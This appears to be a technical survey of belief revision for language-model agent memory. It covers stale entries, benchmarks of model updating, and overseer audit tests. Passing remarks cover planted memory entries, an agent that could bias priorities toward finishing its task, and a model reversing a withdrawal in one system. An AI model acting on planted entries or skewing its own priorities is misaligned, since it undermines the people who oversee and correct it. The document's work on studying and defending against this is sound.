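Belief merging treats all sources alike, regardless of which came first. Konieczny and Pino Pérez describe it as building a coherent picture from conflicting sources of equal reliability. The result must also satisfy given conditions, called integrity constraints. Under the nine postulates of their standard framework, the result must be consistent if the constraints are. If the sources and constraints can all be true together, the system must keep everything. If two sources conflict, the method may not simply side with one.

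A common method is to pick the situation with the fewest disagreements among those that the constraints allow. In the tank example, the inputs are that the gauge is calibrated (from the certificate), that it shows 40 (from the telemetry), that the pressure is 40 (from the log), and that the pressure is not 40 (from the inspector). The constraint is r1.

| Way out | Sources contradicted | Sources contradicted without the log |
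|---|---|---|
| Reject the inspector | 1 | 1 |
| Reject the certificate and the log | 2 | 1 |
| Reject the telemetry and the log | 2 | 1 |

With four independent sources, the method rejects the inspector's input. If the log is a copy and the designers leave it out, the method produces a three-way tie, and the merged result implies only that exactly one of the three remaining sources is wrong.

Majority rule again fails when sources copy each other. If ten dashboards repeat the gauge's reading and each counts as a source, they will outvote several inspectors. Another method instead minimizes the largest disagreement with any one source. Here every possible situation completely contradicts at least one source, so all the situations tie and the method can't choose between them. Neither method can correct an error in r1, because both treat it as a protected rule.

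### Keeping both claims

The system can also suspend judgement. It keeps all four claims, marks them as disputed, and relies only on conclusions that hold however the conflict is resolved. This is often the right response while somebody looks for more evidence, but it is not always safe. If *v* were about a relief valve that has to open before the tank bursts, wrongly leaving it shut could be more dangerous than wrongly opening it.

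A paraconsistent logic lets a system keep reasoning with a contradiction in place, because the contradiction does not imply every sentence. *Paraconsistent Belief Revision* (Coniglio, Figallo and Testa, 2024) uses logics in which a sentence can carry a marker that it is consistent. The system can hold both *p* and not-*p* without having to accept unrelated claims, as long as *p* has no marker. If the system accepts a sentence and its marker, it can't give up the sentence until it has removed the marker.

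This stops the contradiction from spreading, but it doesn't make the valve safe. The logic still lets the system infer *v* from *p* and "if *p*, then *v*", so the system would conclude that the valve may be opened while also believing that the pressure is not 40. The designer would need a further rule that no disputed claim can justify an action.

### Who should set the priorities

Most of these methods need somebody to supply a ranking, a threshold, a core or a set of constraints. The agent is a poor choice because it could favour the claims that let it finish its task. The sources have a similar conflict of interest. A software company may be impartial, but it won't know that the night operators copy the gauge reading into the log, so the log doesn't independently confirm the gauge.

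The people responsible for each subject are better placed to set the priorities. A plant's engineers, for example, know which instruments are independent and which certificates tend to be out of date. They should set the priorities before a conflict arises, when nobody yet knows whom the ranking will favour. Alqithami's contracts are a model for this, because they fix in advance which evidence permits which change and which rule takes precedence. The program records a certificate for each change that the evidence triggers, so an auditor can check that the system followed its rules.

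Fixed rules will sometimes be wrong in cases that nobody foresaw. Alqithami's own simulations show that the contracts are vulnerable when errors in the evidence are correlated, as with the copied log. But the main benefit of fixed priorities is that an overseer can predict what the system will do, and letting the system adjust them during a dispute would remove that benefit. It is better for a person to overrule the ranking in the individual case and record the reason, and for the engineers to change the ranking afterwards if the problem recurs.

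### When to ask a person

If an agent referred every conflict to a person, that person would soon be approving its suggestions without reading them. Many conflicts don't need human review. If every plausible resolution leads to the same action, the agent can act and record the conflict as unresolved. If it can check another source, such as a second gauge, it should do so before asking a person.

The valve is different because each way of resolving the conflict leads to a different action. If the log is independent, the probability that the pressure is 40 is about 0.59, so opening the valve is worthwhile only if opening it at the wrong pressure would do less than about 1.5 times as much harm as wrongly leaving it shut. If the log is copied, that limit falls to about 0.15 times. For most tanks, a wrong opening is probably far worse than a delay, so the agent should leave the valve shut and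 ask. If delay is also dangerous, the designers need to choose a default action in advance for when nobody answers in time.

The system should refer two other kinds of conflict to a person, even when the odds look clear. The first casts doubt on a protected entry, such as r1, which the system has no authority to change. The second can't be resolved without something that the store does not record. Here it would help to ask the operator how he got the number 40, because his answer could lower the probability that the inspector is wrong from 59% to 13%.

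The store should record the person's answer as a decision about what the system should act on, with a name, a date and a reason, and keep the rejected claims. The decision does not make the accepted claim true, so if another inspector disagrees the following week, the system should reopen the dispute and not count the earlier decision as further evidence about the pressure.

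## Whether a program or the language model should carry out the revision

Either a fixed program or a language model can apply the rules for changing a belief store. A program acts on entries in a formal notation and does the same thing every time, but it can't detect that "the pressure is 40" conflicts with "the tank is empty" unless somebody has put both into a form it can compare. A language model reads the entries and edits them by judgement. It will often detect the conflict, but it may also delete an unrelated entry.

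### Kumiho's versions and tags

Park's system, Kumiho, leaves revision to a program, and Park claims to prove that it satisfies the basic AGM postulates. It stores memory as a graph of items. An item, such as "colour preference", has a series of versions that nobody can alter once the program has saved them. (Park calls them revisions, but "version" avoids confusion with the operation.) Movable tags such as "current" point to versions, and the belief base is the content of all the tagged versions. When a user who preferred warm tones asks for cool ones, the program does three things:

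1. It saves a new version that contains "cool tones".
2. It adds a link showing that this version supersedes the old one.
3. It moves the "current" tag to the new version.

"Warm tones" is then outside the belief base but still on disk. To give up a belief without replacing it, the program removes the tags from every version that contains it, or marks the whole item as deprecated, which hides it from ordinary searches.

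An overseer can undo a change by moving the tag back. The program also records every tag movement, so an overseer can find out what the system believed at any earlier time. Stores that overwrite their entries lose this history. *Fortunate Recall* (2026) reports that two such systems, Mem0 and Memory-R1, gave invented answers in about 90% of its tests on retracted claims. The paper also proves that any store in which a claim is only present or absent will lead to wrong answers half the time if half the questions are about what is true now and half are about what the user has retracted.

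Kumiho is also fast, because it only has to save a version, add a link and move a tag. It draws no logical inferences, which avoids the heavy computation of exact AGM revision but also causes most of the problems with its proofs.

### Testing the proofs

Park claims to prove that revision satisfies success, inclusion, vacuity, consistency and extensionality, and that contraction satisfies relevance and core-retainment, a related but weaker condition. Park deliberately rejects recovery, which is reasonable because, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, recovery fails for belief bases.

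In Park's logic, each entry is an atom made of an item, a field and a piece of text, such as (color-pref, summary, "warm tones"). Distinct atoms are independent, so none implies or contradicts another. The proof of the success postulate works because the new version contains the new claim and has the tag. The consistency postulate holds, but only because every collection of atoms is consistent. A store that listed both "warm tones" and "cool tones" as current would satisfy it, as would a store about a tank with "the pressure is 40" under one item and "the pressure is not 40" under another.

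This makes vacuity fail. Vacuity requires the system to lose nothing when a new claim is compatible with its beliefs. "Cool tones" is compatible with "warm tones" in Park's logic, yet the program drops "warm tones". When Park describes a real case, in which a user's favourite colour changed from blue to black, the explanation is that vacuity did not apply because the new belief contradicted the old one. Park can't have it both ways:

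| If "warm" and "cool" are | Consistency | Vacuity |
|---|---|---|
| Compatible, as in the logic | Holds, even if the store keeps both | Fails, because the program drops "warm" without a conflict |
| Contradictory, as in the real case | Needs a new proof, since Park's relies on atoms never contradicting each other | Does not apply, so the program may drop "warm" |

A designer could repair this by adding axioms that forbid a field from having two values at once. These axioms need only "not" and "and", which Park's language already has, rather than the richer logic that Park warns would run into known impossibility results for description logics (languages for defining categories and relations). The designer would have to redo the proofs with the axioms in place, and the axioms would catch only conflicts within one field of one item.

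The proof of relevance has a more direct counterexample. Relevance lets a system remove an entry only if that entry helps to imply the claim it is giving up. Suppose one version contains both "the gauge is calibrated" and "the pump was serviced in May". The program gives up the calibration claim by removing the version's tag, so the system loses the pump claim too. Park concedes that adding the pump claim back would not restore the calibration claim, but treats the two as connected because they shared a version. But the postulate concerns logical consequence, which doesn't depend on where a program stores a claim. The proof of core-retainment has the same gap. Park's formula for relevance is actually the one for core-retainment, because it leaves out the condition that the test set must include everything the system kept.

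Both postulates hold if each item contains a single belief. Park offers this as an option, but by default a new version replaces everything in the old one. The language model then has to copy the unchanged beliefs into the new version, and any it omits are lost from the belief base.

Contraction can also remove too little. Suppose the tank store contains A, B and r1 as separate entries, and an overseer withdraws *p*. The program looks for versions that state *p* and leaves all three entries in place. In Park's logic nothing follows from them, because r1 is just text, but a language model that reads them can still conclude that the pressure is 40. Park acknowledges that the operation ignores claims that several entries jointly imply, and defends this as necessary to keep the computation manageable. Relevance and core-retainment can't expose the problem because they only limit what an operation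 removes, so an operation that never removed anything would satisfy both.

Park also ran 49 automated tests covering all seven postulates, and Kumiho passed every one. The hardest included ten revisions in quick succession, values that differed only in capitalization, and items named "color" and "colour". These tests help find bugs, but passing them can't make a general claim true when it has a counterexample. None of the difficult cases Park lists puts two unrelated beliefs in one version.

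In the blue-and-black case, a search for "favorite color" after the change returned both versions, with blue ranked above black (4.70 against 3.27). The search filter excludes deprecated items, but the program had only replaced a version within the item. Park instructs the agent to prefer the newer memory when two conflict. So the program's revision took effect only if the language model followed that instruction.

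Park acknowledges many of these limits. The proofs cover the belief base but not what a search returns, the logic can't express "at most one active preference per topic", and the two supplementary postulates remain unproved. Proving them would require an entrenchment ordering, and Park doubts that one criterion can suit every kind of belief, because recency seems right for preferences, supporting evidence for facts, and a confidence score for inferences. Kumiho also scored well on benchmarks of conversational memory, but Park points out that the main one never requires a system to detect a contradiction, while the 49 tests don't measure whether the agent behaves any better. In *Closing the Feedback Loop*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) nevertheless cite Kumiho as showing that these formal guarantees are feasible for agent memory. Kumiho instead shows that versioned storage with an auditable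 history is feasible, and such storage is useful even without the proofs.

### How well language models revise

*AGM-Bench*, presented at an ICLR 2026 workshop, tests whether models obey the postulates when they revise by judgement. It gave seven models, including o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, 2,400 synthetic scenarios. All seven usually accepted the new claim and avoided contradicting themselves, but they systematically violated inclusion and what the benchmark calls preservation, which means leaving unrelated beliefs alone. If a model with these faults learned that the pressure was not 40, it would accept this, but it might also start asserting that the pump is broken or stop believing that anyone had serviced it.

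Over repeated revisions, the models became more likely both to keep claims that the scenario had retracted and to give up claims that the new evidence didn't affect. The two named models, both trained to reason at length, did better than standard chat models on a single revision but deteriorated faster over a series. A belief store may go through thousands of changes, so its reviser needs to stay accurate over a long series more than it needs to excel at a single revision.

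Language models that miss fewer necessary revisions often make more unnecessary ones. In *Belief Revision: The Adaptability of Large Language Models Reasoning*, Wilie, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2024) tested about 30 models and found that those good at updating often did worse when no update was needed. *DeltaLogic* (2026) makes small edits to the premises of logic problems. Some of the small models it tested kept their old answers, and some switched to "uncertain". Others mostly revised correctly but occasionally changed an answer that should have stayed the same.

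Newer models still make these errors. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Models Change Their Minds?*, gave models a list of possible rules, such as "the numbers ascend" or "the sum is over 10". Each turn added evidence, for example that 3, 8, 1 breaks the hidden rule, and the model had to name every rule that was still possible. In a pilot of 135 examples, which also included irrelevant remarks, Qwen3.5-Plus, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.2 had error rates between 20% and 47%.

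The researchers then trained a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, by rewarding answers that overlapped with the correct list, which a program had computed. They trained one copy on the rule task and another on diagnosing faults in a small electrical circuit. The table gives failure rates on the rule task. An example counts as a failure if the model gets it wrong in any of three attempts, so the rate for a single attempt would be lower.

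| Qwen3.5-9B | Changed its answer when it should not have | Failed to update after a correction | Misled by irrelevant text |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 47% | 60% | 84% |
| Instructions on how to track beliefs | 49% | 69% | 81% |
| Trained on the circuit task | 31% | 34% | 42% |
| Trained on the rule task | 6% | 8% | 19% |

Instructions barely helped the model, while training helped a lot, and the improvement partly carried over from one task to the other. But the program that supplied the correct answers makes no errors on this task, because every rule and piece of evidence is already in formal notation. There is little reason to have a model revise entries that are in that form.

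Stronger models have appeared since these tests and probably make fewer errors, but a store that changes often requires a very low error rate. If a model damages the store in 1% of changes, and the errors are independent, the chance of making 100 changes without damage is about 37%.

### From sentences to entries

Few messages are written in formal notation, so both designs depend on a language model to turn sentences into entries. Park calls this step "pre-formal" and says its quality limits what the proofs can guarantee.

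One common failure is to store the same fact under two names. In Kumiho the model chooses the item's name, so it might save "warm tones" under "colour preference" and later save "cool tones" under "design taste". The program would then find nothing to supersede, and both would count as current beliefs. *Compaction, decay and reinforcement in a two-tier conversational memory* (2026) gives an idea of how often names fail to match. Its model extracted 8,276 facts and 11,902 links to related people or things from ten long conversations. A program matched names by the words they shared and discarded unmatched links. Of the 11,902 links, 38.8% named something that the store did not contain, mostly because of a slight difference in a compound name. This figure measures failed name matches, not false claims, and the links recorded only that things were related. But if a store records dependencies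 by name, a slight difference in a name could break those too.

StateGraph, the system in *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not*, gives each fact a standard identifier that stays the same across versions. This helps the program find the old entry, as long as a reworded fact gets the same identifier.

Extraction also loses qualifiers. When a speaker in those conversations called a novel gripping, the system stored only that the speaker had read it. In a tank store, "the gauge is calibrated for pressures below 30" could become "the gauge is calibrated", and r1 would then apply to a reading of 40, which the certificate does not cover. *Fidelity Before Structure* (2026) found that extraction sometimes misses negative preferences or turns them into positive ones. *MemTrace* (2026) traced many of Mem0's errors to facts that it had never stored or had weakened. In one case, the assistant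 gave a complete list of Portland music venues, but the extractor returned nothing. The extractor also tended to omit that a task was finished, so the assistant later planned it again.

It is unclear how far better models will solve this. *Fidelity Before Structure* reports that a second pass over the same text made almost no difference, and that using GPT-4o did not remove the loss. The paper concludes that the problem is what extraction discards, not the skill of the extracting model. However, GPT-4o is an old model, and the rerun covered only three conversations. For now, the safest response is to keep the original words beside each entry so that an overseer can compare them. Extraction also has benefits. The model in *Compaction, decay and reinforcement in a two-tier conversational memory* turned phrases such as "two weekends ago" into calendar dates, which helped it answer questions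 about time.

Missed contradictions are harder to repair than lost words because, like a missing nogood, they leave no trace in the store.

### Proposals from the model, checks by a program

Since the model is needed to interpret language and the program is better at applying rules, an obvious compromise is for the model to propose changes and the program to check, carry out and log them. The table shows one way to divide the work.

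| Step | What the model proposes | What a program can check | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing an entry | A one-sentence claim | The required fields and a link to the original words | The entry omits a condition |
| Matching | The existing entry about the same fact | That the entry exists and has the right subject | The same fact is also stored under another name |
| Finding conflicts | Pairs of claims that can't both be true | That every reported conflict has a recorded outcome | Nobody reports the conflict |
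| Retiring an entry | The claim to give up | Source priorities, protected entries and recorded dependents | A dependency is missing |

Some checks only test format. *MemORAI* (2026) describes a program that discards output in the wrong format before it reaches the store. A low rate of format errors is therefore weak evidence of accuracy.

Kumiho has a stronger set of checks for its periodic clean-up. A language model reviews memories in batches of 20 and recommends which to deprecate. The program blocks the deprecation of any memory that a person has marked as published, and of more than half of the reviewed memories in one run. It also records every action in a report, and operators can do a trial run first. But because the limit applies to each run separately, a biased model could deprecate half of the remaining memories every night without exceeding it, and 97% would be deprecated after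 five nights. Park suggests a limit of 20–30% for medical, legal and financial uses, and admits that the safeguards can't prevent gradual damage from a consistently biased model.

Asking a model more than once can reduce hasty deletions. *MEMOIR* (2026) asks a model in three different ways whether a new entry replaces an old one. One prompt tells it to argue against the deletion and to keep the old entry if there is any reading on which both are true and useful. This protects valid history, but it could also preserve stale claims, because a determined reader can reconcile almost any two sentences. For example, "the pressure is 40" and "the pressure is not 40" can both be true if they refer to different moments.

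Evaluations must therefore count both kinds of error. *DyadMem* (2026) measures the share of a model's deletions that are wrong, but this share is undefined for a model that deletes nothing, so the benchmark also scores whether the model finds the entries it should delete. *Reliable Agent Memory through Fine-Grained Transactions* (2026) provides 5,422 examples in which the right response to a statement is to add it, revise an entry, ignore it, reject it or defer the decision. Deferral would suit the dispute about the tank. A model that correctly chooses to revise can still fail by changing the wrong record.

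Numbers from the model need particular care. In *Belief Memory* (2026), a model estimates how strongly an observation supports a claim, and a program combines the estimates using a formula called noisy-OR. In its standard form, the formula combines two pieces of evidence, each with strength 0.6, into a confidence of 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84. The arithmetic is exact, but *Belief Memory* warns that the model's estimates are not calibrated probabilities. The formula also assumes that the two pieces of evidence are independent, so if a log entry was copied from the gauge, counting both would raise the confidence from 0.6 to 0.84 without adding information.

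For an overseer, the main benefit of the division is that each change has a traceable cause. Nous, the system in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026), logs the probabilities before and after each update, with the time and the text that prompted it. An auditor can then tell whether the model misread the evidence or the program's rule was unsuitable. The log should include confirmations and refused proposals as well as changes. Cochinescu's program creates no log entry when a user's correction agrees with the stored value, so an auditor couldn't count how many people had confirmed that value.

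In Cui and colleagues' system, by contrast, language models make all the judgements. One evaluates whether each stored rule helped with a prediction about share prices, another adds that evaluation to the rule's permanent record, and a third decides which rules to retire. This is defensible there because predictions can soon be checked against the market, but most entries in a belief store never get such a test. The calibration claim, for example, might not be checked again until the next inspection, and a mistaken edit could guide the agent until then.

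In any case, the model should not be able to set an entry's status directly, because it may reverse a withdrawal, as the writing model did in one variant of Tether. Even when only the program sets the status, withdrawals still depend on recorded reasons, and the survey *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) lists their reliability across memory systems as an open question.

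## Whether the model's answers follow the store

A program can keep a store in perfect order and still have no influence on a model that answers from elsewhere. A system follows its store if it meets two conditions:

- **Adoption**: while the active entries imply a claim, the system answers and acts as if the claim were true.
- **Withdrawal**: once nothing active in the store supports the claim, the system stops doing so. It admits that it doesn't know, or checks again.

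The second condition is harder to meet, because the model may also have learned the claim in training. If a manufacturer lowers a tank's pressure rating and an engineer withdraws the old figure from the store, a model that learned the old figure in training may keep using it.

An answer can also depend on an entry without mentioning it. In *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not*, Sun and He (2026) say that a draft depends on a fact about the user if changing the fact would change the substance of the draft. For example, a list of weekend ideas for a user who has moved from Seattle to Austin may be full of Seattle parks but never state where the user lives.

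A system can fail to follow a current entry in three ways. The retrieval program may leave the entry out of the model's context, which is the only one of the three failures that better search helps with. The model may receive the entry but answer from parametric knowledge instead. Or the model may receive the entry alongside an obsolete version and use the old one.

### Entries that never reach the model

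*StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) tested retrieval on 892 real facts that changed between 2010 and 2020, such as which team a cyclist rides for. The basic memory stored every version, and each question asked for the current one. A search that ranked entries by similarity to the question put an outdated version first for 53% of the 468 test questions, which is unsurprising because the old and new sentences differ only in the name of the team. Re-ranking the two best matches by date put the current version first 92.5% of the time.

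Variation in names caused more trouble. One memory replaced old versions of a statement by looking for the subject's exact full name. It ranked the current version first for 97% of the questions, but for only 17% when later statements used short forms, such as "Ebrard" for "Marcelo Ebrard". A more tolerant name matcher raised this to 71%, and to 83% when the program also applied it to the question.

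A system can even store the right statuses without using them. In a smaller test of 150 facts, the memory system Graphiti marked 157 of 179 superseded statements as invalid, but its default search ignored the marks and ranked the current version first for only 35% of the questions. When Murshed made the search put valid entries first, that share rose to 83%. An auditor who read Graphiti's store would have found mostly correct statuses but learned little about its answers.

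### An old entry beside the new one

Models readily use a stored entry when no other information competes with it. In *The Memory Trust Gap*, Hu and Ramachandran (2026) gave four small Qwen3 models tasks that could be completed only by using a stored note. When the note was out of date, the models still acted on it in 92–100% of cases.

Competing entries affect whether the model's answers follow the store. Murshed compared two memories that returned the same current entry first for every question. One had deleted the old versions. The other had kept them, so the model also read them further down the list.

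| Model | Old versions deleted | Old versions kept, no dates shown | Old versions kept, years shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 98.3% | 32.7% | 98.3% |
| GLM-4.6 | 97.9% | 68.4% | 95.7% |

Without dates, the models had no reliable way to identify the current version, so the middle column isn't evidence that they disregarded the store. When the years were visible, they nearly always chose correctly.

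Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, numbered the entries and told the models in the prompt that a higher number replaces a lower one. For each of 74 facts with an older version, the model first received the newest statement and three unrelated ones. The researchers then replaced one unrelated statement with the old version. Accuracy fell from 100% to 44.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 100% to 87.8% for Qwen3-14B. All 50 wrong answers from the two models gave the old value.

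The facts were artificial, however. The newest statement might give the capital of France as Harare, while the older one gave it as Paris, so the obsolete entry matched the model's own knowledge. That knowledge alone wasn't enough to override the newest statement, because both models always gave the newest answer, such as Harare, when the old statement was absent. But the experiment can't show how much harm an obsolete entry does when the model's own knowledge doesn't support it. Poikarayil and colleagues suggest testing this by using unfamiliar names or reversing the order of the statements.

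Retrieving more text didn't help. With a history of 455 statements, Qwen2.5-7B answered 45% of 100 questions correctly when the program retrieved about four statements, and 32% when it retrieved about 34. The retrieved statements included the newest one every time.

Dates can mislead a model too. In another test by Hu and Ramachandran, the prompt contained an authoritative source with the correct value, such as a calendar listing a meeting in Room B, and a stale note listing it in Room A. The three larger models almost always ignored a plain note. When the researchers made the note look more recent and more credible, the largest model, with 8 billion parameters, followed it every time, and the smallest followed it 63% of the time. The increase appeared as soon as the note was dated one day later than the calendar. The larger models read dates more accurately, which may be why a false date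 misled them more.

A program that summarizes old entries in a belief store and saves the summary under today's date could make an obsolete claim look like the newest. The store should therefore give the model the period for which a claim holds, as well as the date it was saved.

Hu and Ramachandran also compared two remedies: labeling the items with sources and dates, and removing the stale item. The 8-billion-parameter model was right 41% of the time with both items unmarked, 95% with labels, and 100% with the stale item removed. The smallest model was right 49%, 79%, and 95% of the time under the same conditions. It is safer for the program to keep retired entries out of the context than to show them with a warning, except when the question is about the past.

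### When memory does worse than no memory

*TEPA* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when a once-correct memory becomes wrong. A simulated agent had to pick the right tool for a type of file, and halfway through the simulation the right tool changed without notice. While the change was in effect, an agent whose memory only added entries succeeded 21.0% of the time, compared with 30.9% for an agent with no memory and 95.0% for one using the TEPA system.

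TEPA stores each lesson under a key, such as the type of task and file, and counts the later observations that support it (*s*) and contradict it (*f*). It estimates the chance that the lesson still holds as

(*s* + 1) / (*s* + *f* + 2)

Once there are at least five observations, the program revokes the lesson if this value falls below 0.3. The lesson moves to an archive, where an auditor can still read it but the agent's ordinary search can't find it.

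This rule alone would revoke lessons slowly. A lesson with 3 successes would be revoked only after 9 failures, and one with 20 successes only after 49. TEPA therefore also revokes a lesson when it has at least three recent uses and fewer than 34% of them succeeded. With revocation removed entirely, the success rate fell back to 21.1%.

A memory that simply overwrote old lessons also scored 21.0%. It saved only successes, so an agent that kept choosing the old tool had nothing to save. A store like this can't correct a belief that keeps the agent from trying anything else.

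A fixed program acted as the agent, so these figures show what happens when an agent follows whatever it retrieves, not how a language model treats old entries. Zhou and colleagues used a real model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, in a separate test on changed facts. It answered 58.3% of the questions correctly with add-only memory and 89.0% with TEPA, but overwriting old facts also gave 89.0%. TEPA also needs a reliable key for each entry. It scored 4% on questions that required several facts in sequence, and zero on the longest histories.

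### Larger models, and the step from knowing to acting

Most of these experiments used small models. Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, tested larger ones on 400 scenarios in which a new statement makes an old one obsolete without contradicting it. For example, a user who cycles to work later mentions a broken leg. The benchmark then asks three kinds of question:

- **Direct**: does the user still commute by bicycle?
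- **Loaded**: since the user rides every day, can you create a maintenance plan for the bike?
- **Open**: can you suggest a commute plan for this week?

In the table, the first figure is for changes to the same fact, such as a new home city. The second is for changes that matter only through their consequences, such as the broken leg.

| System | Direct | Loaded | Open | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
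| GPT-5.4 | 35% / 9% | 2% / 2% | 29% / 17% | 15.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% / 69% | 30% / 14% | 71% / 55% | 55.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 30% / 10% | 0% / 0% | 11% / 2% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini with CUPMem | 91% / 89% | 78% / 75% | 32% / 43% | 68.0% |

The models in the first three rows read the conversation history directly. When asked about a fact that had changed, Gemini 3.1 Pro usually recognized the change, but it often went along with a request that assumed the old fact.

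CUPMem revises its memory as each statement arrives and keeps stale entries out of later answers. With it, a weak, old model outperformed Gemini on direct and loaded questions but still failed most open requests. Accurate statuses in the store therefore improved what the system said about the user much more than they improved its plans.

Poor retrieval caused only some of the failures. With another memory system, LightMem, the model failed on 79% of open requests and 99% of loaded questions even when the new evidence was among the retrieved entries.

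Newer models probably do better than these, but size alone may not be enough. *Supersede* (2026) found that when an agent had limited room for memory, neither a larger model nor a larger memory closed the gap in keeping facts current, though training the model on the task closed part of it.

### What makes a model side with the text

In 2021 Shayne Longpre and colleagues replaced the correct names in passages with wrong ones and asked models questions about the passages. About 47% of the time, the models gave the answer learned in training instead of the one in the passage. Augenstein (2026), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, still reports that language models often ignore context that conflicts with what they learned in training.

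How often a model's answers follow the store depends heavily on the situation. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) asked five recent models 450 factual questions, each paired with a sentence that gave a wrong answer.

| Situation | How often the model followed the text |
|---|---|
| The text comes with the question | Claude Sonnet 4.6: 99.1%; GPT-5.5: 98.4% |
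| The model has already given its own answer | Claude Sonnet 4.6: 85.1%; GPT-5.5: 84.0% |
| The same, for obscure and for well-known facts | Llama 4 Maverick: 84.6% and 53.8% |
| The prompt asks the model to use its own knowledge | Between 6% and 71% across the five models |

How a store presents its entries strongly affects whether the model follows them. The program should put an entry into the context before the model answers, and the prompt should make clear that the store takes priority. The model is less likely to follow an entry that changes mid-session, because it may already have relied on the old value. It is also less likely to follow corrections to well-known facts than corrections to obscure ones, such as a pump's service date.

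In *Memory vs. Context?* (2026), Fouilhé, Asher and Muller repeated a 2023 experiment on 31 models with up to 32 billion parameters. A typical prompt stated that the capital of Poland is London and then asked for the capital of Poland. Larger models tended to answer from memory more often, although this varied between model families. Replacing the false sentence with a coherent passage of about 120 tokens made every model more likely to follow the text. The wording of the question mattered most. For Qwen3-14B, changing it to "Of course, the capital of Poland is" shifted the share of answers from memory by 95 percentage points.

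The trend for larger models to rely more on memory seems to conflict with the 98–99% that Jeripity Venkata found for much stronger models. This may be partly because 19 of the 31 models had no training to follow instructions. But Fouilhé and colleagues found that such training made one family of models rely more on the text and another rely more on memory, so a designer can't assume that a new model will treat the store as the last one did.

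Following the text isn't always desirable either, because a model that accepts 99% of false sentences is just as open to planted entries. Sterelny raised this danger about Otto's notebook.

### Correcting the answers with a solver

Another approach leaves the model as it is and corrects its answers afterwards. BeliefBank (Nora Kassner and colleagues, 2021) stores a model's yes-or-no answers about animals and plants, and rules that connect them. When answers break the rules, a program called a constraint solver changes some of the answers. BeliefBank also adds relevant stored answers to the prompt for later questions. ConCoRD (Eric Mitchell and colleagues, 2022) uses a second language model to estimate which answers contradict or imply one another, so nobody has to write the rules. In REFLEX (Kassner and colleagues, 2023), the model also generates reasons for and against each answer, and the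 solver looks for the most consistent combination of answers and reasons. REFLEX made answers more consistent by 8 to 11 percentage points without reducing accuracy.

The solver's task is known as weighted MaxSAT. Each answer has a weight, usually based on the model's confidence, and the solver looks for the set of answers that fits the rules while overturning as little weight as possible. Suppose a model gives these answers about the tank:

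- **L**, "the operator's log entry of 40 is right": yes, with weight 0.9.
- ***p***, "the pressure is 40": no, with weight 0.6.
- ***v***, "the valve may be opened": yes, with weight 0.7.

The rules are r2 (L implies *p*) and r3 (*p* implies *v*). The model's answers violate r2. Of the eight possible combinations of truth values for L, *p* and *v*, four satisfy both rules.

| L | *p* | *v* | Answers overturned | Weight lost |
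|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | *p* | 0.6 |
| No | No | Yes | L | 0.9 |
| No | Yes | Yes | L and *p* | 1.5 |
| No | No | No | L and *v* | 1.6 |

The solver picks the first row and changes *p* to "yes". BeliefBank and ConCoRD also let the solver break a rule with a penalty, which is useful when a rule may be wrong.

So far this makes the model's answers agree with one another, but not with a store. To connect them, a designer can turn the store's active entries into constraints that the solver cannot break. If the store contains not-*p*, only the second and fourth rows remain. The solver picks the second, so it drops L but still reports that the valve may be opened. AGM contraction had the same gap, and it can be fixed in the same ways, with a stronger rule linking *v* to *p* or a record of what *v* depends on.

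A solver can correct only answers that somebody has expressed as sentences and passed to it. If the agent sends a command directly to the valve, the solver cannot intervene.

Some recent systems also use an outside check, but apply it to stored entries. In *Reliable Post-Retrieval Assembly for Agent Memory* (Reddy and Challaram, 2026), the model first lists every retrieved statement that could answer the question, and a separate step then picks the newest. With GPT-4o-mini, average accuracy was 67% when the model answered in one step, 76% when it made the list and then picked from it, and 78% when a program picked from the list. Most of the gain came from splitting the task, although the one-step version also used a more random sampling setting. The method helps only when the newest statement is the right one. On 45 questions about updates in long conversations, it got 26 right, while answering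 directly got 29 right.

Sun and He instead check the model's draft answer. Checking only a draft's stated claims caught 6% to 38% of the outdated assumptions in answers to open requests, so their system starts from the store. It lists the facts that have changed, checks whether the draft fits each current value, and rewrites the draft if it doesn't. Before a change can trigger a rewrite, a program confirms that the old and new quotations both come from real entries and that the new one is later. On the STALE benchmark, with Claude Sonnet 5 writing the drafts, the system scored 73.6%, compared with 69.2% for a control with the same evidence and number of model calls. The method brought no gain on a harder set of scenarios, so it may not work for every kind of change.

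### The entry-swap test

An overseer can test a deployed system by changing only one entry in the store and comparing the system's answers and actions before and after. The test should run on a copy, so that no real valve opens. Suppose the store contains A, B, r1, r3 and the pump's service record, and the tester replaces A with "the gauge failed its calibration check today". A system that follows the store should respond as follows.

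| Test | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| "Is the gauge calibrated?" | Yes | No |
| "What is the pressure?" | 40 | Unknown |
| "As the gauge is calibrated, record its reading as the pressure" | Records 40 | Objects |
| "Drain the tank" | Opens the valve | Leaves the valve shut and asks for another reading |
| "Did we consider the gauge calibrated yesterday?" | Yes | Yes |
| "When was the pump serviced?" | May | May |

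The second and fourth rows test inferred consequences, which the changed entry doesn't mention. The answers in the last two rows should stay the same. *PACMI* doesn't count it as an error to answer a question about the past by using an outdated memory as evidence of what was once true.

Tests of a correction should check unrelated questions as carefully as affected ones. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Memory in Language Agents*, propose judging a correction by its effect on the intended use, its effect on all other uses, and its cost. In their example, a release depends on a finished implementation and a valid audit receipt, but the receipt is invalid. Resetting both items prevents a wrong release, but it makes the agent repeat finished work in half the cases. A test limited to the release would give this the same score as changing only the receipt.

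Language models can give different answers to the same prompt, so the tester should also run each test twice on the unchanged store. Only differences beyond this normal variation count as effects of the swap. The tester should also search logs, summaries and the current conversation for other copies of the old claim, because the model may be reading one of those.

When the system fails, the tester can find the cause in three steps:

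1. Check the retrieval log. If the new entry never reached the context, the search is at fault.
2. If it did, remove any obsolete versions from the context and ask again. If the answer is now right, the old version was the cause.
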